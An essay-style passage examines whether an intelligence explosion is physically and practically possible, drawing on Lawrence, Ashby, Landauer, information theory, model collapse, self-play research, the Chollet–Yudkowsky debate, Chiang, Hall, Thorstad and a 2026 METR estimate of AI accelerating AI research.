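The evolutionary argument is therefore compatible with almost any date for human-level AI. Chalmers endorsed it in 2010 but said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The date matters a great deal in practice. In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman remarked that AI by 2100 would affect what people should do about climate change, while AI in the year 3000 would be mostly of theoretical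 interest.

We can learn even less from evolution about a runaway chain, in which each new system has to be better at building the next. An octopus is far cleverer than its wormlike ancestor, but it doesn't design its young, and its mutations are just as random as the worm's were. Humans are the only animals that have begun to design other minds. Natural selection took about four billion years to produce them, and they have been building electronic computers for less than a century.

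## Is an intelligence explosion like a perpetual motion machine?

Inventors spent centuries designing wheels and pumps meant to run for ever without fuel. None of them worked, and two laws of physics explain why. Energy can change form but nothing can create it, so no machine can keep giving out more energy than it takes in. The second law of thermodynamics rules out a subtler design, such as a ship that powers its engines by cooling the sea around it. The sea holds plenty of energy, but turning its heat into work with no other effect would reduce total entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which does not fall in an isolated system. A planet can circle its star for billions of years without fuel, but drawing power from its motion would slow it down.

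An intelligence explosion can sound like a perpetual motion machine because each machine designs a more intelligent one, and the extra intelligence seems to come from nowhere. If intelligence obeyed a conservation law, physics alone would rule out a machine that starts an accelerating chain of better machines.

### Lawrence's car without fuel

Neil Lawrence, who studies machine learning at the University of Cambridge, made the comparison in November 2025 in a blog post called *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagined the carmakers of 1925 investing heavily to be the first to sell a car that needs no fuel. He wondered whether the billions going into superintelligence were the modern equivalent, and called its promise "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion".

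In a footnote, Lawrence specified that it is investing in a "superintelligence singularity" that resembles investing in perpetual motion. A machine that beats the best humans at nearly every intellectual task would be like a very good car, and by 1925 cars could already outrun everyone who designed them. Only a machine whose intelligence kept growing without limit would be like a car that runs without fuel. The comparison therefore supports the claim that machine intelligence cannot grow without limit, but not the claim that machines cannot exceed people across nearly all intellectual work.

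The comparison rests on the theory in Lawrence's *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), which describes a set of variables sealed off from any outside observer. In the game, the sum of the variables' individual uncertainties never changes. For example, two coins that always land the same way up have one bit of uncertainty each, so the sum is two bits. Together they have only one bit of uncertainty, and the other bit is the information each coin carries about the other. If the coins gradually stop matching, their joint uncertainty rises to two bits and the shared information falls to zero. Lawrence writes this as *I* + *H* = *C*, where *I* is the shared information, *H* is the joint uncertainty and *C* is constant. Within the game, the system drifts from order to disorder, as a sealed box of gas does.

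In the November post, Lawrence called the theory "clearly still a long way from its destination" and expected to have made some clumsy mathematical errors. Two months later, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), he asked whether related ideas could yield an impossibility theorem for intelligences that predict everything, and said he didn't know. He was much firmer in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, the notes for a March 2026 talk, where he wrote that unlimited self-improvement "violates conservation of information". In October, in *Information and Intelligence* (2026), he again posed the comparison as a question: "Same fundamental impossibility?"

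Even a finished version of Lawrence's theory would apply to an intelligence explosion only if someone showed that the explosion must happen inside a sealed system. His conservation law holds because he assumes that no information can enter or leave the game. But an AI company's computers draw power from the grid, and its models can read new papers and receive experimental results.

### Ashby's stoker

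W. Ross Ashby answered a similar objection in 1956 in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He wrote that medieval engineers, who understood levers, cogs and pulleys, could have argued that no machine could amplify a man's power because no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet by Ashby's time, one man could keep every wheel in a factory turning by shovelling coal into a furnace.

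The stoker breaks no physical law, because neither he nor the furnace creates energy. He controls the factory's power by lifting coal into the furnace with his muscles, but the energy that turns the wheels comes from the coal, which burns to make steam. Lifting five kilograms of coal by a metre takes about 50 joules, while burning it releases more than 100 million.

Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, since producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that if someone recorded the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as binary code, the code would contain cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. It would contain any false equation of the same length just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive",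 because the child stops writing the false equations.

Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then picks out the stones. Ashby measured the gain with an example about a telephone. A man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, so choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory. The one-bit choice has triggered a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits. A *selection amplifier* is Ashby's term for a device that makes more, or finer, choices than its designer made in building it.

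The other 14.6 bits came from the directory, which plays the part of the coal. A sceptic can fairly object that people had already written down the answer, and the secretary only had to look up a name. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, meets this objection better. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles would not stay steady at the centre, a selector changed the settings inside the boxes until they did. It drew on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Ashby decided what counted as success, but he did not know which settings would achieve it.

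Ashby even thought of entropy's tendency to increase as the amplifier's driving power. An engineer raises ore from a mine by connecting it to something whose entropy will rise anyway, such as burning fuel. Similarly, Ashby connected "unsolved" to instability and "solved" to rest, then let the machine run until it settled. He meant entropy in the mathematical sense used for random processes, not the sense used for heat engines, so this is a parallel rather than a result in physics. Still, he modeled his method for building a machine more intelligent than its designer on the same law that made Lawrence doubt an intelligence explosion.

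The amplifier needs trials to make its selections, and as with the 100 switches, the number of trials depends on whether it can test the parts of a problem separately. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible settings. At one test a second, trying every combination would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, while setting the parts one by one would take a little over a day. Most real problems probably fall in between, and Ashby could not say in general how long they would take.

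A selection amplifier can therefore exceed its designer without breaking any conservation law. But an intelligence explosion would also require each amplifier to make better amplifiers. The factory does not train a better stoker, and the Homeostat did not design a better Homeostat. Ashby's argument permits amplifiers that improve on themselves in this way, but does not establish them.

### How much room physics leaves

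A thought experiment called Maxwell's demon led physicists to a link between intelligence and energy. The demon is an imaginary creature that guards a tiny door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones through the other, so one side heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work. The demon could then use the temperature difference to run an engine for ever. One resolution of this paradox is that the demon has to remember what it saw and eventually erase its memory. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

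Thinking therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, but that minimum is very small. In *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, Lawrence used a low estimate of the human brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that each operation erases one bit. The minimum is then about 100 joules a year, while the brain uses about 600 million. Lawrence pointed out that his minimum leaves out the energy used to gather and move data and the losses in any real device.

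The calculation nevertheless weakens the thermodynamic argument for the breadth claim. On Lawrence's assumptions, a device running on the brain's 20 watts could perform several million times as many operations as the brain does before reaching Landauer's limit. More operations do not guarantee more intelligence, but this limit would not stop a machine at the human level.

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), Takahashi and Hayashi apply the limit to how efficiently a machine can learn. They put the ceiling at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits learned per joule at room temperature, which they describe as far beyond current hardware. They also warn about an accounting error familiar from perpetual motion designs. A machine supplied with blank memory can learn while giving off almost no heat, but preparing that memory takes energy. Leaving that energy out of the calculation makes the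 machine appear to beat the limit.

### Does processing create information?

If intelligence depends on information, a law against creating information would be a more direct obstacle to an intelligence explosion than the law against creating energy. Two theorems look like such a law.

The first is the *data processing inequality*. Suppose that *X* is some fact about the world, *Y* is data about it, and *Z* is anything a person or machine works out from *Y* without looking at *X* again. For such a chain, *X* → *Y* → *Z*,

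*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A thousand analysts could study the report for a year and never get more than 0.53 bits out of it.

The second theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A billion digits of π look random, but a short program can print them, so their complexity is low. If a program *f* turns *x* into something else, then

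*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *x*. In other words, a result can be hardly more complex than the input and the program together.

In the 2019 Mind Matters article *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, used the first theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that AI is a form of data processing, so it can only reduce the information in its data. More information requires more data, which requires faster processors. Chips cannot keep improving forever, so he concluded that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible".

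The theorem is sound, but it limits a machine to what its data contain, not to what its designers know. Tycho Brahe's records contained more about the motion of Mars than Brahe understood. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion largely by processing those records. The same inequality applied to him, and he still learned something important, so it does not prove that a machine cannot.

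Holloway's conclusion therefore depends less on the theorem than on his forecast about chips. He thought AI might soon reach a peak beyond which further improvement would not be worth the cost. Models have since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so "soon" was wrong. He could still be right that hardware will eventually stop improving. That would rule out unlimited growth but would not show where growth would stop.

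The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, developed a broader idea he calls *conservation of information*. In the version he worked out with the engineer Robert Marks, a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and a better search with probability *q*, which gives the better search an advantage of log₂(*q*/*p*) bits. But the chance that a search picked at random from all possible searches would be at least that good is no more than *p*/*q*.

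Suppose, for instance, that one of 1,024 boxes holds a prize. A blind guess succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A search limited to four boxes that include the prize succeeds once in four, an advantage of eight bits. The chance of picking such a good search at random is at most 1 in 256, so finding it also takes at least eight bits of information. The better search still depends on that information, but at an earlier stage. Dembski concluded that evolution must have received its information from an intelligent source, which is close to Descartes's reasoning about the source of an intricate machine's design.

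The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem covers every conceivable search equally, including those that favour the empty boxes. It does not show that the information behind a successful search came from a mind. Thicker fur evolved because of cold winters, and Samuel's checkers program learned from its games. Ashby noted that small changes in a design often have small effects, which also helps a search. Where this holds, as it does for much of aircraft design, an engineer can steadily improve a design. Dembski could fairly ask why the world is regular enough for this to work, but machines can use that regularity as well as people can.

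### What a machine can gain by computing

Both theorems also leave out the work of finding out what follows from what is already known. The game of Chomp shows how large the gap between knowing something and knowing its consequences can be. Two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top-left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it, along with any squares left in the rectangle between it and the bar's bottom-right corner. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

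The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. Suppose instead that the second player could always win. If the first player began by eating only the bottom-right square, the second player would have a winning reply. But any reply would also have eaten the bottom-right square had it still been there, so the first player could have opened with that move and won, which contradicts the supposition.

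This proof doesn't show what the winning move is. On a bar three squares high and four wide, the only winning move is to eat the two-by-two block in the bottom-right corner. A player has to find it by examining the positions that could follow. A short program can do this for any bar by starting from the poisoned square and labelling each larger position as won or lost. The number of positions grows quickly with the size of the bar, from 35 for a three-by-four bar, counting the empty one, to about 138 billion for a 20-by-20 bar and about 10²⁹ for a 50-by-50 bar.

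A complete guide to perfect play on the largest of these bars contains hardly more information than the rules, by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program could in principle print it. But someone who knows the rules still has to run the program to get the guide, and for the 50-by-50 bar this simple method would take far too long. A machine that finished a calculation nobody else had finished could play better than its programmer without any outside information about the game.

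Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, find the same puzzle in AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play like AlphaGo Zero's. The rules and the learning method take little space to write down, but the trained network takes megabytes. Both theorems imply that AlphaZero has learned almost nothing new, which Finzi and colleagues think is plainly wrong. The theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know every consequence of the rules.

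They propose a measure for observers who lack that power. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. To define it, they consider every program *P* that can predict the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The epiplexity is the length of the winning program, which represents the structure it captures. The second term for that program measures what still looks random to this observer. A repeating pattern scores low on both. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because no program can usefully predict it.

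Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule, to show that computing can create this kind of information. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The models quickly learned rule 15, which makes a simple repeating pattern, but learned nothing from rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from randomness. They kept improving on rule 54 throughout training, because it produces shapes that move and collide in partly predictable ways. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

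A model can also learn a skill that nobody used to make its data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that names the culprit at the end. A model that can predict the name must have worked out the crime from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to work out the hidden entries from the sequence, which the program that made the sequences never had to do because it read them from the table.

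Epiplexity can explain where a machine's extra ability comes from without contradicting either theorem. Some of it comes from computation that the maker never did. The measure is still new, though, and Finzi and colleagues can only estimate it by training networks. They have proved that it can grow without limit, but the growth they proved is very slow, much slower than it appears to be in real text. They also warn that high epiplexity does not mean the structure is useful. For example, a model could learn a lot about rule 54 without getting better at anything people care about.

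### Models that learn from their own output

Even if computation can create learnable structure, a model may not be able to improve for ever by writing its own training data. The best-known obstacle is *model collapse*, in which models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of the last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how common patterns grow more common while rare ones disappear.

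Much of this comes from chance in sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model writes. In a sample of 1,000 words, it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear and the next model learns only from that sample, that model may never use the word, and then no later model can learn it. Each generation loses a few more words. Xie and Hu report that in a simplified version of this loop, with no real data added after the start, the output eventually shrinks to a single outcome.

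Lowering a model's temperature speeds up the loss. In chess, a low temperature removes rare but brilliant moves along with the scattered blunders, so a model trained on the resulting games would have almost no examples of those brilliant moves.

Model collapse is the closest thing in AI research to a machine running down without fuel, but whether it happens depends on how the training loop works. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable, at least for data that follow a bell curve, when each generation's synthetic data completely replace the real data. If even 1% of the data remain real, collapse is no longer inevitable. However, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that developers need more human data than earlier work had implied. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good the first model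 is and how the amount of training data changes, and adding synthetic data to a growing collection can have very different results from replacing the collection. No single percentage of real data is likely to be safe for every system.

The share of real data can even shrink over time. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses a simple model in which a fraction α of each round's training mix is real, so a fraction 1 − α of the old error survives. Suppose real data make up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. After 99 rounds, the real share has fallen to 1%, but only 1% of the first model's error remains. This calculation shows what is possible, but developers can't rely on it because it ignores the new errors that come from small samples.

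Checking synthetic data before using them can also help avoid collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) shows that in linear regression, where a model fits a straight line or plane to data, under suitable conditions training on checked predictions can produce a better model than the original. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a perfect checker would stabilise training, but choosing data by the standards of one narrow collection makes the output lose variety faster.

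Models often judge their own work poorly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to refine their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often fail to correct a mistake even when told where it is. Mathematics and programming are easier because a proof checker or a test can reject a wrong answer however convincing it looks. The checker only has to do a calculation whose result the model cannot influence, and doesn't have to supply new facts about the world.

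Games have a similar advantage because the rules decide who won, and a system that plays against itself always has an equally strong opponent. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, asked why self-play is less reliable for language models. In these systems, one model invents problems as the proposer, tries to answer them as the solver, and judges the answers as the verifier. Many of these systems improve quickly and then stall or get worse. In one, the proposer tended to set trivial problems, such as a function that returns whatever number it receives.

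Liu and colleagues think that self-play keeps teaching a model only when three conditions hold:

- Setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and the proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver. Otherwise the problems become too easy to teach it anything.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more time to think, so that it can absorb harder material.
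- The system must look for new information outside itself, choosing documents or tasks that suit its current level.

Their experiments use three kinds of programming problem. The solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or writes the program from example inputs and outputs. Problems that required writing the program contained the most learnable structure, as measured by epiplexity, and more capable proposers set problems with more of it. Larger solvers found more structure up to a point and then less, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to memorising. When they let a model continue playing against itself, the amount of structure in its problems rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily, and the solver got worse.

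These small experiments support Liu and colleagues' explanation of why systems stop improving more than their proposed solution. The researchers did not build a system that met all three conditions and show that it kept improving, and they admit that the first condition currently works only where answers are easy to check. Their explanation fits AlphaGo Zero's success, since the winner of a game is easy to check and the opponent improves as the player does. But AlphaGo Zero needed no outside information, so the third condition may matter less in a game whose rules already contain everything there is to learn.

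### What the comparison rules out

Some descriptions of an intelligence explosion resemble perpetual motion. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) studies when intelligence could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose a system's capability, *I*, grows at a rate of *aI*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *a* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. Let capability start at 1 and *a* be 1 per year. If *p* is 2, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If *p* is 1, it grows about 22,000-fold in ten years but never becomes infinite.

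No physical machine could follow the first curve to its end. Computers need power and have to move data through wires and memory, and Jafari and colleagues show how fixed limits on power and data movement can limit the rate of improvement enough to rule out infinite growth. This excludes the last part of Bostrom's model, in which intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months, but not a thousandfold increase before growth slows. Diminishing returns might stop the process much earlier, but whether they would doesn't follow from conservation laws.

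A machine also can't get the benefits of computation without doing the computation. A system that knows the rules of the game Chomp still has to work through the positions to find a winning move, or find a shortcut, which also takes computation. An intelligence explosion would therefore need computers as well as ideas, and would have to wait for more computers whenever it didn't have enough.

Some knowledge cannot be gained through any amount of computation. If two theories predict the existing data equally well, processing that data further cannot show which is true. Someone has to make a new observation that could distinguish them. According to Zenil and colleagues, a self-improvement loop is most likely to fail when models from the same family propose the changes, set the targets and judge the results. Such a loop can become more consistent with itself without becoming more accurate.

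They do not think people have to stay involved. An automated laboratory could run experiments and correct its models with hardly any human help, because its instruments would show when a prediction was wrong. But it could work only as fast as its experiments. A machine could design a thousand drugs overnight, but testing whether one of them prevents heart attacks over ten years would require patients and might take ten years.

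## If no person has designed a greater mind, why should a machine?

The laws of physics allow a machine to design a better one, but that does not mean any machine will. None of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion ask why a machine should do any better.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the case for an explosion in a few sentences of his 1965 paper. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

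1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the gains do not run out until machines have left people far behind.
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

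Most sceptics reject step 4. Good never stated it. He went straight from one better machine to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow.

Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that designs better than any one person might still fail to improve on a whole team's work.

### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network tool Keras, relied on this lack of precedent in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

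Chollet began by pointing out that no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If people eventually create superhuman AI, he argued, the credit will belong to civilisation, meaning countless people working over a very long time with books, computers and mathematics. He expected that the resulting AI, like a single person, would help civilisation build the next AI but could not build it alone.

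Yudkowsky replied that this assumes no single agent can make much more progress on a problem than civilisation already has. Go is a counterexample, since AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass everything people had learned about the game. He also pointed to a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. People communicate slowly, so a thousand brains do not add up to one mind a thousand times as powerful.

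The Go example refutes the general assumption. But AlphaGo Zero could play any number of games entirely on its computers, while AI researchers often have to train an expensive new system to test an idea. Go therefore doesn't show how far one machine could get with AI research.

Chollet's second argument was that intelligence depends on its setting. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. If a mind is fitted to its body, upbringing and problems, engineers cannot make it much more intelligent by improving the brain alone.

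Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it matters here, because most of the "possible problems" it covers have no pattern at all. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a way of predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule estimates a coin's chance of heads from its past flips. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is about two thirds. If the coin had favoured tails, the same rule would have given tails the higher probability. Laplace's rule is therefore more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is accurate for only one kind of coin. A person is more general still, because they can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. None of them can predict a sequence with no pattern,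 but the real world has many patterns, and people have used them to do things they did not evolve to do, such as walking on the Moon.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, which has the same weakness as Dembski's result about searches. Part of Chollet's argument still holds, because a mind does need experience before it can do anything useful. Yudkowsky granted this, but saw no reason why a machine should need thirty years of experience rather than three days.

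Chollet also argued that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve famous problems and gain extraordinary power, but they generally don't. Yudkowsky quoted Scott Aaronson's response: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky added that even those three had brains of ordinary size and design. The differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, and nobody could have predicted from studying the cleverest chimpanzee that a related species would build rockets.

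Chollet's best evidence came from science. He considered it the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Although science keeps absorbing more people and money, he thought it advances at a roughly constant rate, with physics making about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Researchers now need longer training and work in narrower fields, and he expected similar bottlenecks to slow any system that improves itself.

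Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Every child has to learn everything from scratch, whereas machines can copy knowledge from one another. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially. But the economy has also gained billions of workers and a vast amount of equipment, so its growth is weaker evidence than he suggests of what better ideas alone can do.

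Yudkowsky makes a stronger case with a thought experiment. Chollet had written that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold, since the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Even if that guess is wrong, it is hard to believe progress wouldn't speed up at all.

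### Chiang's compiler

Ted Chiang reached much the same conclusion as Chollet in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He argued that the more closely one examines the assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes" (quoted by Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

Chiang observed that people cannot raise their own IQ by thinking about it. Very intelligent people have studied the mind for centuries, and none of them has found a way to become far more intelligent, let alone to do so repeatedly. If intelligence were enough to produce more intelligence, somebody should have begun doing so by now.

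But people also can't copy their own brains, change the copy and compare the two. Developers can do this with an AI system as often as they can afford to, and so could an AI that did their work. They don't need to understand the system fully, because they can test each change and keep the ones that help, as Ashby's chess machine would have done. The human failure to raise IQ is therefore weak evidence about machines.

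Chiang's other example was a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose someone writes a compiler that runs slowly but produces fast programs. If they use it to compile its own code, they get a faster version of the compiler. But the faster version follows the same rules, so using it to compile the same code again produces exactly the same program, and the improvement stops after one round.

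This is a good objection to the view that a program must keep improving once it can work on itself. The compiler stops improving because it can't invent a better way of compiling. An AI that does research could invent one, so it need not stop after the first round, though it might stop later.

Chiang accepted that recursive self-improvement happens, but he thought it happens to civilisation as a whole, not to individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang's essay, agrees. Writing and better notation for numbers, for instance, let later generations think in ways earlier ones could not. But Chiang and Chollet both compare an AI to a single person, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once.

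### The bootstrap fallacy

According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), AI researchers used the term *bootstrap fallacy* long before Chiang's essay for the mistake of expecting a machine to improve itself without limit. Their evidence was half a century of failure. Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their programmers had fixed in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both stalled after early success.

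Hall also gives a more theoretical argument for the fallacy. Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some explanations over others before it sees the data. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can learn. On this argument, any machine that learns fast enough to be useful must have a limited range.

Hall answered that the scientific community has the same problem and gets around it. An individual scientist has a limited memory, becomes set in their ways and eventually dies. But different scientists have different biases, and one may have the right bias for a particular problem. Alfred Wegener, for example, proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall saw no upper limit on what science as a whole could learn. If engineers could build a machine as capable as a human scientist, they could build a whole community of them.

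This is probably the best reply to Chollet and Chiang, because it accepts that communities make most of the progress. But it assumes that machines would disagree as usefully as people do. A thousand copies of one model share the same training and many of the same blind spots, so they may contribute much less than a thousand different scientists.

Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff, because he thought a community of AIs at the level of research scientists would have to exist first. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about the programmers, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026.

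### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad makes the most careful version of the argument from diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and live in deeper water. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

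Thorstad doesn't think that handing the work to machines would solve the problem, because a more intelligent researcher would still be searching the same pool of ideas. He adds that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays just as slow, the whole process is only ten times faster.

He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising steeply. In 1960, a famous model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead.

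Philosophers who expect an intelligence explosion need to explain why growth in machine intelligence won't slow down in the same way. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed no such thing. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still plenty of easy discoveries to make.

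Computer chips, one of Thorstad's own examples, show that growth can continue despite diminishing returns if effort increases fast enough. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became about eighteen times less productive, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put vastly more labour and money into the research. Thorstad rightly says that companies can't keep increasing spending like this for ever. In an intelligence explosion, though, the machines would supply the extra effort, so the outcome depends on whether each gain in intelligence adds enough effort to achieve the next, harder gain.

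### The growth equation

A simple version of the growth equation that Jafari and colleagues studied makes this precise. If *I* is the intelligence of the best machine, then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*<sup>*r*</sup>.

The exponent *r* measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If *r* is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent adds intelligence twice as fast. If *r* is 0.5, it adds intelligence only about 1.4 times as fast, and if *r* is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast.

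Each doubling of intelligence takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before, so doublings get slower when *r* is below 1, stay the same length when *r* is 1, and get faster when *r* is above 1. In the last case, *I* reaches infinity in a finite time, so a real machine could follow the equation only part of the way. The table shows the results when *I* starts at 1 and time is in years.

| *r* | Type of growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Thousandfold increase |
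|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 61 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite after two years | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 1.9 years |

The three cases differ enormously in the long run, but in all of them the first doubling takes between seven and ten months. Anyone watching only the start would find it hard to tell which curve the process was following. The exponent *r* could also change. Thorstad can accept that it is above 1 today and still expect it to fall as the easy improvements run out.

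The computer scientist Ed Felten considered a more pessimistic possibility in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. After a time *T*, it would have grown roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has such returns but said nobody could know for sure.

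His example depends on how he measures skill. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, counting draws as half a win. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, so the same progress can look slow in Elo points and fast in odds.

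IQ raises the same difficulty. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the range from an IQ of about 55 to about 145 corresponds to a roughly hundredfold difference in the computing power used for training. At that rate, ten times as much computing power would add about 45 points. Those 45 points can seem like a poor return on the extra computing power or like a large gain, since they separate an average person from someone in the top 0.2%. An estimate of *r* therefore means little until people agree on what they are measuring.

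### What AI was doing for AI research in late 2026

Until recently, people could argue about step 4 only from analogies such as chess, drugs and octopuses, but by late 2026 there was some direct evidence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

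The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from every developer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI help alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

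METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But it also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Thorstad's bottlenecks may exist, but they had not yet begun to slow AI progress.

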